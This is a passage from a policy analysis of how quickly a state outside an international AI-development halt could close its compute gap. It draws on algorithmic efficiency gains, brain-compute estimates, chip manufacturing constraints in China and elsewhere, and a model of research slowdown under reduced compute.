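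Reasoning models are the most recent large jump. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several models and three science and mathematics tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times and centred on roughly 10, although the extra training for reasoning probably added less than 20% to the compute.

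Roughly half of the gain in the Claude models examined came from longer reasoning at run time, which multiplied the models' output 10 to 20 times. The estimates also depend on guesses about which older model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement.

This jump took little compute. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on the trial-and-error phase of training R1, while leading companies often spend tens of millions to pre-train a model. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $1 million buys three weeks on a thousand chips, or three and a half years on sixteen. These figures leave out failed attempts and the cost of the model DeepSeek started from.

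Smaller post-training methods can require even less. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published methods and estimated how much extra training compute would have given the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and Ho later summarised the usual range as 5 to 30 times.

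| Method | Equivalent increase in training compute | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20× on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9× on many tests | none | 10× |
| A program that has the model plan, split up the work and learn from mistakes | over 10× on coding | none | 80× |
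| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26× on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Training on a stronger model's explanations | about 10× | 2.5% | unchanged |

These gains are mostly narrow. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic, whereas more training compute helps it with nearly everything. Many of the methods also work only on models that are already large. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other papers, have little confidence in any one of them, and don't know how large the combined gain would be. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning into their models, so a state that downloads a recent model already has that gain.

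One percent of R1's training compute is 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in ten weeks. That is below the treaty's 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training, which MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains.

### Why a jump is harder to prepare for

Scher and colleagues treat sudden breakthroughs as a separate danger from the steady decline in the compute needed. They argue that if this requirement fell by exactly a factor of three each year, the coalition would see plenty of signs that the agreement was becoming unstable. At that rate, a state with a hundredth of the compute it needed would take just over four years to close the gap, and the coalition could plan around that timeline. A tenfold improvement would immediately shorten it by two years, and a state that made the discovery in secret would have no reason to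 announce it.

Some breakthroughs would help a state outside the agreement more than others. Most of the Transformer's benefit came only as companies built larger models, whereas reasoning training improved existing models within months. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about future methods that, like reasoning training, make much better use of the compute spent on fine-tuning or running a model. These methods need a capable model to start from, but open-weight models already provide one.

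A single jump of the usual size wouldn't be enough by itself. In the earlier example, a state with a thousand H100s was 80-fold short of a capability requiring 10^27 FLOP, so it would need two tenfold jumps on top of whatever steady progress it made. It was 8,000-fold short of a capability requiring 10^29 FLOP, which would take four. The whole industry has produced only a few advances of that size since 2017.

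### Getting more out of a model that already exists

Some improvements involve no training. In 2026, a supporter of moratoriums on data centres argued that a moratorium would leave much of AI progress untouched. The supporter divided an AI system into six layers and said a moratorium restricts three of them: pre-training, post-training and the computing available to run models. It does little about the other three, which are the program around the model (often called a harness), the instructions and documents the model receives, and the outside services built for it to use.

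A harness is a program that passes tasks to a model and carries out its commands, such as writing a file. The same model's benchmark results differ widely between harnesses. Early evidence also suggests that a human-written text file describing how to do a job raises a model's success rate by about 16 percentage points. Harnesses and files like these are short programs and documents, which a government could hardly embargo.

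Checking answers can also help, since it often takes less work than producing them. Suppose a model solves a task half the time and a reliable program can recognise a correct solution. Two independent attempts raise the success rate to 75% for at most twice the compute. This works for software that must pass a test, but not for tasks without a reliable check, and it helps much less when the model repeats its mistakes.

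There are substantial doubts about this argument. The largest gains from better instructions may already have arrived, in which case all the improvements together might make a fixed model only two or three times as capable, rather than ten. Teams of AI agents that divide up work have looked better in demonstrations than in regular use, and may need smarter models before they become dependable. Testing harnesses and instructions also requires running the model many times, so a chip shortage slows this work too, though much less than it slows training. Even the argument's proponent expects a moratorium to make runaway AI self-improvement much less likely.

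These methods are most useful to a non-party state for causing harm that an open-weight model can almost cause already. They are a weaker route to superintelligence, because a harness can't easily supply knowledge or judgement that the model lacks.

### A brain's worth of computing

Researchers have studied the human brain, the one system known to have human abilities, to estimate how low the compute requirement could eventually fall. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared four methods of estimation. The first adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do. The second scales up from a part, such as the retina, that existing programs can roughly imitate. The third uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of computing to set an upper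 bound. The fourth, which he covers only briefly, is based on how much information moves around the brain.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are required. A single H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second.

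A person takes perhaps 30 years to become an expert, or about 10^9 seconds. The total is then

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP,

which is exactly where the draft treaty's ban on training begins, and four weeks' work for a thousand H100s. Carlsmith's plausible range gives anything from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

If the central estimate is right, it is physically possible for a learning process to reach human ability with 10^24 FLOP. A coalition that left research unrestricted couldn't then rely on its training limit indefinitely, because somebody might eventually find a method that efficient. The minimum could be even lower, since Carlsmith estimates how much compute is enough rather than the least that could work, and the most efficient method needn't resemble the brain's.

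The calculation doesn't show how to find such a method, and Carlsmith warns repeatedly that the right software may be very hard to create. He also leaves out how much memory a computer would need and how fast it would have to move data. A machine that can do enough arithmetic can still fall short on both.

It also leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce a newborn's brain already organised for learning. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that all nervous systems performed about 10^41 operations over that time. She treats this as an upper bound on the computation needed to develop human-level AI, and the true requirement is probably many orders of magnitude lower.

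A common reply is that the genome is too small for evolution to have passed on much knowledge, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, while R1's parameters take up almost 900 times as much space. The genome's small size does suggest that the brain's learning method has a fairly short description, but finding a short description can still take an enormous search. Human researchers can search far more intelligently than evolution did, though nobody knows how much work that saves.

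Cotra allowed for inferior methods by multiplying the lifetime figure by a factor centred on 1,000, which raises the estimate to around 10^27 FLOP. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that Cotra's reasons for ruling out very low compute requirements would not apply if researchers instead built AI on the brain's own principles of learning.

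In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes also takes the brain's computation as a good upper bound on what running a human-level AI requires. Estimates vary enormously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has claimed that far less would be enough, while a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was orders of magnitude higher. Byrnes mentions the view that the first human-level systems will barely work on the world's largest clusters, and that how efficient they later become matters less. That view is reasonable in a race, but later efficiency matters a great deal in a halt that has to last for decades.

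### How much further software could go

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much room for improvement remains. They start from a future AI that can fully automate AI research and assume that its developer trains it with 10^28 FLOP. Its training would be 10,000 times less efficient than a human lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty in both the AI's training compute and the human equivalent, they put the gap at a factor of 100 to 1,000,000.

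Davidson and Houlden then add up ways in which a computer could learn more efficiently than a brain. The largest gain comes from more experience. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. By the Chinchilla rules, a much smaller network trained for much longer could do as well with 10 to 100,000 times less compute. They estimate that better-chosen and better-presented material could reduce compute by a further factor of at least 9 and perhaps 3,000. The remaining gains come from features of the brain that a programmer could change, such as slow signals and learning rules that use only nearby information.

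All of this multiplies to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. They lower the upper end to 10 because some items may overlap, which makes the total 6 to 16 orders. They admit that much of the estimate is guesswork.

Davidson and Houlden's limits describe how much more capable an AI could become with the same training compute. They think the scope for reaching the same capability with less compute could be much smaller. A compute-poor state depends on this second quantity, which they don't estimate. Using their limits to calculate how little compute a small state would need gives absurd results. Sixteen orders of magnitude below 10^28 FLOP is 10^12 FLOP, which an H100 performs in a few thousandths of a second.

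The historical record is weak evidence here because nobody has observed efficiency gains this large. Davidson and Houlden report a hundredfold improvement over three years for GPT-2's level of performance and know of no gain much larger. Ho and colleagues' equation implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They caution that their results are not compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones.

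### Something other than deep learning

The third danger Scher and colleagues describe is an approach to AI other than deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that all leading developers now use. They expect such an approach would probably need far less compute, and they say the agreement would not survive if the approach succeeded.

The brain is the best argument that a much more efficient learning method exists. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person becomes an expert after about a billion pieces of data, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens. The two units aren't directly comparable, but the difference is so large that the brain very likely learns more efficiently. Its method may not work well on AI chips, however, because the brain's hardware and way of learning evolved together, and a state outside the agreement would have to use whatever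 chips it could get.

Ho argues, in a piece published by Epoch AI, that large savings at today's levels of compute are probably quite hard to discover, since otherwise someone would have found them already. The argument is stronger for an approach that needs very little compute, because thousands of university researchers have long had small clusters and good reasons to look for one. Their failure so far doesn't show that no such approach exists, but it suggests that a small national programme shouldn't expect to find one quickly.

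A state with little compute would be less handicapped in this search than in ordinary deep learning. If a method really needs little compute, a small experiment should show that it works. But Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A state with few chips might spend years on one of those ideas. It would also need excellent scientists more than chips, and most of those scientists live in countries that the coalition hopes to include.

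The halt itself could change the odds of a breakthrough. Companies now put most of their effort into deep learning because it keeps improving as they add chips. A state that can't get the chips has a strong reason to try other methods, and could draw on decades of published neuroscience. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition extend its research restrictions to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. This would stop scientists in member states from finding such a method first, but it would also leave the search to states outside the agreement.

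## What chips an excluded state could make or keep

A state outside the agreement needs chips to run its algorithms, however efficient they become. If the coalition stops selling it AI chips, it could get compute from four sources: the chips it already owns, graphics cards, new chips built with older manufacturing processes, and eventually an advanced chip industry of its own. How much each could supply depends on which parts of the existing supply chain the state can do without.

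### From design to finished chip

American companies design most AI chips and dominate the software that chip designers use, according to *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report says Chinese designers depended on that software in 2020. Design is probably the easiest step to copy, since it takes engineers and computers rather than a factory. *Defying Moore*, a paper on the economics of older chips, gives 18 months as the typical length of a design project. But engineers design an AI chip for one manufacturing process, using technical data that the factory supplies, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. A state that stole Nvidia's plans would have to rework them for whatever factory it could use.

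The factory builds the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and "immersion" versions focus it further through a layer of very pure water. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only ASML supplies them, and they cost about $120 million each in 2020. ASML also has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines, according to an analysis quoted in Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*.

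Chip manufacturing processes are named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser transistors. A factory with only DUV machines can get down to 7 nm by multipatterning, which builds up one fine layer from several coarser exposures. In its 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI expects that using multipatterning to go below 7 nm would lower output, raise costs and increase the risk of failure.

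Even with good machines, tiny defects ruin some chips, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² AI chips would work, because 0.70^(800/137) is about 0.12. TSMC has had far more practice than anyone else at producing working chips. China's leading contract manufacturer, SMIC, gets substantially fewer good 7 nm chips from each wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Turning a wafer into finished Huawei processors also takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

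An AI chip also needs memory that can deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips connected to the processor by thousands of tiny wires. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market. Stacking the chips is difficult, and the HBM that Chinese companies can make is two generations behind.

The last step is packaging, which puts the processors and memory side by side on a slab of silicon with dense wiring. China is relatively strong here because its companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Epoch AI finds that many of the tools for bonding chips together are outside American export controls. But a mistake at this stage can waste all the good parts in the package.

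### Chips already in the country

MIRI argues that a non-party state's stock of chips will gradually shrink, since chips "break down with use and become obsolete with age". Obsolescence matters much less for the coalition's barrier than it would in a race, because an H100 will perform as many operations per second in 2036 as it does now.

An old chip uses more electricity than a new one for the same work, but a state can easily afford the extra power at a small scale. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a thousand H100s would use 1.5 megawatts, which would cost about $1.3 million a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips would cost about $34 million at the H100's launch price.

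Breakdowns are a more serious problem, but nobody knows how serious, because Nvidia only began shipping the H100 in 2022 and none has been running for a decade. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) assumes a typical chip lasts three years, but companies also retire working chips when newer ones are cheaper to run. A state that couldn't buy replacements would keep its chips for as long as they worked. It could also leave some switched off as spares.

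Suppose a tenth of the chips fail each year. A stock of 1,000 falls to 590 after five years and 350 after ten. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it drops 243-fold in five years, and the state's compute, as a share of what it needs, still rises 143-fold. Chips would have to fail at an extremely high rate for wear to cancel out even the slower estimates of algorithmic progress. Wear matters much more if the state's researchers are a small, isolated group and make little algorithmic progress.

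### Graphics cards

Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games and professional design, some of them powerful. Epoch AI compares Huawei's Ascend 950PR, an AI chip, with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card. Both are rated at 2,000 trillion operations per second in a low-precision 4-bit format, and their memory is equally fast. Epoch AI rates a sister chip with the same processor at about half an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. On that basis, about two thousand RTX Pro 6000s would match a thousand H100s on paper. Gaming cards are weaker and have less memory, but shops sell them in very large numbers.

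The cards are much less useful for one large training run than these numbers suggest. Chips that train a large model together must exchange data constantly. In one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, special links let each chip send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, though even these chips can send only 100 between racks. Graphics cards lack such links, so a large group of them would spend much of its time waiting for data.

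Graphics cards are better suited to small experiments and to running existing models, where each card or small group can work alone. A state could therefore use graphics cards for research and save its AI chips for the final training run. Barnett's catalogue of improvements showed that much useful research on algorithms can be done on a few chips.

### What an older process costs

Khan estimated in 2020 that chips made with state-of-the-art processes, which he defined as 16 nm and below, were at least ten times more cost-effective over three years than similar chips made with older processes. The estimate included both production and operating costs. The difference came largely from electricity, because larger transistors use more of it.

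The cost of making a given processor varies little across newer processes. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces the group's estimates for a hypothetical graphics processor, which would cost $238 at 5 nm, $233 at 7 nm and $331 at 16 or 12 nm. The processor had 90.7 billion transistors, according to eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs*. A 16 nm wafer costs $3,984 and a 5 nm wafer $16,988, but these prices imply that the 16 nm wafer yields the equivalent of only 12 processors instead of 71.

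The industry cost modeller Scotten Jones objected to these estimates in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020). He argued that CSET had misunderstood how TSMC writes off its equipment, which made wafers look too cheap at 90 nm and too expensive at 5 nm. He accepted that the figures weren't wrong by an order of magnitude. If he is right, older processes are at a greater disadvantage than CSET calculated.

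*Defying Moore* has more recent figures for cost, power, area and speed. The table shows them relative to 5 nm, which the paper lists as the H100's process. The last column combines density and speed to show how much silicon a chip needs for the same peak rate of arithmetic.

| Process | Cost per transistor, CSET estimate (2020) | Cost per transistor, newer estimate | Power for the same work | Silicon for the same peak speed |
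|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1.4× | 2.2× | 3.0× | 13× |
| 12 nm | 1.4× | 1.9× | 2.3× | 9× |
| 7 nm | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 2.6× |
| 5 nm | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 3 nm | not estimated | 1.0× | 1.0× | 0.6× |

The disadvantage in actual use could be smaller than the last column suggests. A chip spends part of its time waiting for memory, and a 12 nm chip can use the same memory as a 5 nm one. *Defying Moore* divides the work of a language model into 64% limited by arithmetic, 26% limited by memory and 10% limited by other delays. Moving from 12 nm to 5 nm speeds up the arithmetic about 8.9-fold and the delays perhaps 2.1-fold, but does nothing for memory. The overall gain is then

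1 ÷ (0.64/8.9 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.1) ≈ 2.6.

This calculation probably underestimates the penalty for a state with an old factory. The shares come from BERT, a small language model by today's standards. If a larger model spent 90% of its time on arithmetic and the rest on memory, the same equation would give a gain of 5. The calculation also assumes that the 12 nm chip has memory as fast as its rival's. In practice that means HBM, which the coalition would control.

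*Defying Moore* proposes a specialised 12 nm design that beats the H100 in simulation. No one has shown this with a finished chip. Huawei has a more advanced manufacturing process and strong reasons to build such a chip, but its best chip in 2026 has half the H100's arithmetic speed.

### Matching a thousand H100s

Suppose a state with access to a 12 nm factory wants the equivalent of a thousand H100s. CSET's figures imply that a 5 nm wafer provides about 43,600 mm² of usable chips, so a thousand chips of 800 mm² would take 18 wafers. Matching their peak speed at 12 nm takes nine times as much silicon, or about 165 wafers. Those wafers would cost less than $700,000 at CSET's price. Even if only one chip in ten worked, they would cost under $7 million, before memory, packaging and networking.

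The machine would need about 9,000 large chips if arithmetic were the only limit, or 2,600 if the more optimistic calculation is right. It would draw about 3.5 megawatts, and the electricity would cost $3 million a year. A government could easily pay for this, but it would still have to design the chip, find memory for it, connect thousands of chips and write software to use them efficiently.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, about half as many as Nvidia's H100, so the state would need 2,000 of them to match a thousand H100s. At the price Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000 each, they would cost $40 million, not much more than the H100s. Huawei is further behind Nvidia's newer chips. Nvidia's B300 performs 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar as the 950DT, though the two may be equal in memory speed per dollar.

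Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and a new system due in late 2026 is supposed to link 8,192. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with any other at full speed, but in Huawei's larger system, data for a distant chip passes through shared connections that can become congested. Epoch AI thinks good software could make up some of the difference, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge.

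The software for Huawei's Ascend chips is currently a weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them and couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia chips. If a state got half the usual share of the Ascend chips' rated speed, it would need 4,000 of them instead of 2,000.

A determined state could afford to make and run a thousand H100-equivalents using an older process, but the cost becomes prohibitive at the scale of a leading company. Buying a thousand H100s and powering them for three years costs about $38 million. Khan's tenfold penalty for very old processes would raise that to $380 million. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents would cost $38 billion.

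### China's attempt

China's programme is the best available test of how far a country can get under export controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia is expected to ship.

Much of Huawei's production has relied on foreign parts. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies (the silicon that does the computing) made by TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company. Chinese firms also collected about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American restrictions took effect. Estimates indicate that some of the memory for the 2026 chips still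 comes from abroad.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, but Huawei's designs clearly reflect a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei gave its 950PR chip slower memory and intended it mainly for processing the text a user submits, which needs less memory speed than generating a reply. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

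SMIC's factories are less of a constraint for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts their advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei shares this capacity with other designers such as Cambricon, which also depends on SMIC to meet its target of 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at around 5 to 7 nm until at least the end of the decade.

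SMIC has advanced using imported lithography machines. China bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, but export controls have kept out all EUV machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to stockpiled ASML equipment rather than domestic breakthroughs.

The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese companies had begun making immersion DUV machines (*China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*). TrendForce (2026) gives a target of about five machines for the year, which James (2026) compares with 130 for ASML in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The most advanced Chinese model is similar to one ASML designed in 2008 for 32 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the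 country's ASML alternative*.

Even these machines depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the leading model uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which supplies them only to ASML. Some other critical parts come from Japan. The analysis that Slashdot quotes puts commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. That is compatible with The Information's report, which describes only a handful of machines that still need long testing.

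EUV is further off. A prototype completed in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025 can generate EUV light, but TrendForce reported in September 2026 that it had yet to produce a working chip. Former ASML engineers helped to build the prototype, and officials hope for working chips between 2028 and 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China’s Project Manhattan?*. In October a Chinese start-up demonstrated a separate 15-watt light source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The start-up promises a commercial product in three to five years.

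The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within the next decade. They suspect that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to attract funding and persuade the United States that export controls are futile. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalls Chinese claims about a DUV machine a few years ago but has not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

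Huawei plans to get around the lithography problem by stacking processors vertically. It began with phone chips in 2026 and intends to use the technique in AI chips from 2030. Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both layers have to work. If 12% of large dies work, only about 1% of randomly paired stacks would.

### Russia, India, Iran and North Korea

The smaller states that might stay outside an agreement are much further behind in chipmaking. Russia's leading chipmaker, Mikron, makes chips at around 65 nm and above. India has many chip designers, mostly employed by foreign companies, but its first large commercial factory, a project of Tata and Taiwan's Powerchip, is intended for 28 nm and older processes. Neither Iran nor North Korea is known to have a plant that could make a modern AI chip.

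Khan's penalty of at least tenfold applies to chips at 28 or 65 nm, and at 65 nm the true figure is probably much higher. To make better chips, these states would need lithography machines that ASML would no longer sell them. If China had joined the coalition, they couldn't buy Chinese machines either. China's best machine is comparable to ASML's from 2008, even though China has a huge domestic market and decades of experience, and its engineers could study imported machines while they built their own. A smaller country that started under a full embargo would probably need decades to build an independent supply chain, if it managed at all.

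Buying parts in secret is more realistic. At CSET's 2020 prices, the $500 million that Huawei spent through its shell company would buy more than 50,000 wafers at 7 nm, and matching a thousand H100s takes about 50 such wafers. A thousand H100s contain about 5,000 memory stacks of the size that Chinese firms stockpiled, which is less than 0.05% of the 13 million they collected. A small state could therefore match a thousand H100s with purchases that would be far too small to matter to China and far easier to miss than the Chinese purchases.

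### Why better chips don't spread like better algorithms

Chips have been improving quickly for anyone who can buy them. Computation per dollar grew by about 49% a year, after inflation, between early 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* (90% interval 36% to 66%). Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia's H100 of 2022 performed 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 of 2016, an average increase of 60% a year. Computation per watt has grown by 34% a year in leading AI supercomputers.

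If algorithms cut the compute needed for a capability threefold each year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, the cost of that capability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware adds a little over a third to the rate of progress from algorithms alone. If algorithms instead cut the compute needed 20-fold a year, which is Scher's estimate for catching up, hardware adds only 13%.

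A state cut off from the leading factories gets almost none of these gains, because its H100s don't become faster when Nvidia releases a new chip. The gains depend closely on new products. In Epoch AI's figures, computation per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. During a halt, the coalition's own restrictions on chip research would slow these improvements for everyone.

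The state could still get more out of the chips it has. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia system generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. Training has less room for improvement, because a run that already achieves 40% of the rated speed can become at most 2.5 times faster. These gains are also one-off, so the state's computing capacity would then stay flat or slowly decline unless it smuggled in more chips or found a foreign factory to make them.

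### If China is outside

If China is outside the coalition, hardware progress is a major part of the problem. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would add about 44% to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. Some of that output depends on foreign memory, which a strict embargo could cut off. But Huawei's projected million H100-equivalents in 2028 would need only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In one year, those chips could perform ten thousand times as many operations as the draft treaty permits in a training run.

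Epoch AI doubts that the gap in compute between China and the United States will narrow much in the two to three years after April 2026, but is less certain about later years. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, but comparable to the total operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

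China could also sell chips to other states outside the agreement. At Epoch AI's assumed price, a government with $40 million could then buy the 2,000 Ascend chips in the earlier example instead of trying to build them. That would be about 0.1% of Huawei's production for 2026.

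## How long a compute-poor state would need

The time a state outside an agreement would need depends on the size of its compute gap and on how fast the gap shrinks. If the gap shrinks by the same factor every year, then

years = ln(compute gap) ÷ (ln(yearly algorithmic factor) + ln(yearly hardware factor))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The algorithmic factor is how many times less compute the capability takes each year, and the hardware factor is how many times more operations the state's chips perform. A state that gets no new chips has a hardware factor of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so only algorithms close its gap.

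| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 100-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 8.7 years | 13.0 years | 17.4 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 20× | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |

The rates span most of the published estimates, from the sceptical figure for GPT-2's level of ability to Scher's best guess for catch-up progress. The time needed to close a gap grows with the logarithm of its size. In the earlier example, a state with a thousand H100s had one-eightieth of the compute needed for a capability requiring 10^27 FLOP. It would close that gap in four years if the compute required fell threefold each year, or in a year and a half if it fell 20-fold. If the capability required 10^29 FLOP, the gap would be a hundred times larger but would take only about twice as long to close, about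 eight years at the slower rate or three at the faster one.

These times leave out the final training run, which the example assumed would last a year. A state that starts training early has to keep the methods it started with, so it may finish sooner by waiting for better ones. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the state finishes soonest by waiting until the run would take about 11 months. For a 100-fold gap, the wait and the run then add up to 5.2 years. If the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, the best run lasts four months and the total is 2.2 years.

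The table assumes that the state benefits from the whole world's progress, but after a global halt it would have to make most of that progress itself.

### A tenth of the compute

The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is meant to describe how research produces progress. It simulates a leading AI company until it develops superintelligence (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The company uses its staff and chips to run experiments, which improve its software. As its AI systems become more capable, they take over the coding and later the choice of experiments.

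A July 2026 analysis using a modified version of this model estimated that such a company would take about six times as long to get from one capability milestone to the next if it lost 90% of its research compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The comparison is with a company that keeps all its compute, and it assumes that neither company gets more afterwards. The cut applies equally to experiments, running AI researchers and final training runs.

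Some models calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute a company has ever used by the efficiency of its current software. This method gives misleading results when compute suddenly falls. If the analyst cuts the accumulated total tenfold, the company's best AI system appears to become less capable, even though the company still has the same system. If the analyst leaves the total unchanged, the calculation applies each new algorithm to training done before the algorithm was discovered, which makes the cut seem to do little harm.

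The July analysis instead treats effective compute as something a company adds to over time, so better software improves only the training that comes after it. Suppose a company has accumulated 100 units and is adding 100 a year. After a tenfold cut in its compute, it adds 10 in the first year. If its software doubles in efficiency each year, it adds 20 in the second year, 40 in the third and 80 in the fourth. The total grows by 10% in the first year, then by 18%, 31% and 47%. Progress falls sharply and then partly recovers, until capability grows as fast as software improves.

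The cut also slows software improvement, because the company runs fewer experiments. Two equations describe the process, where E is accumulated effective compute, T is the number of training operations per year, and S is software efficiency.

growth rate of E = T × S ÷ E

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^b

The exponent b measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as the easy ones run out. Research effort is proportional to compute raised to the power z. If z is 0.4, which is roughly what the model's developers estimate for a small change in compute today, ten times the compute yields 2.5 times the research effort.

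Now compare the company that keeps its compute with one that has k times less, at the point where each reaches the same capability. If the second company is progressing N times more slowly, the first equation implies that its software must be k/N times better, to make up for having less compute. Better software also means that further improvements are harder to find. Putting this into the second equation gives

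N = k^z × (k/N)^b

and solving for N gives

N = k^((z + b)/(1 + b)).

If improvements don't get harder to find, b is zero and progress slows by a factor of k^z, solely because of the lost research effort. If they get harder very quickly, better software can't make up for missing chips, and a tenfold cut in compute slows progress almost tenfold. With z at 0.65 and b at 0.5, the same cut slows progress 5.8-fold, close to the published median. At any given capability, the company with less compute then has software 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's.

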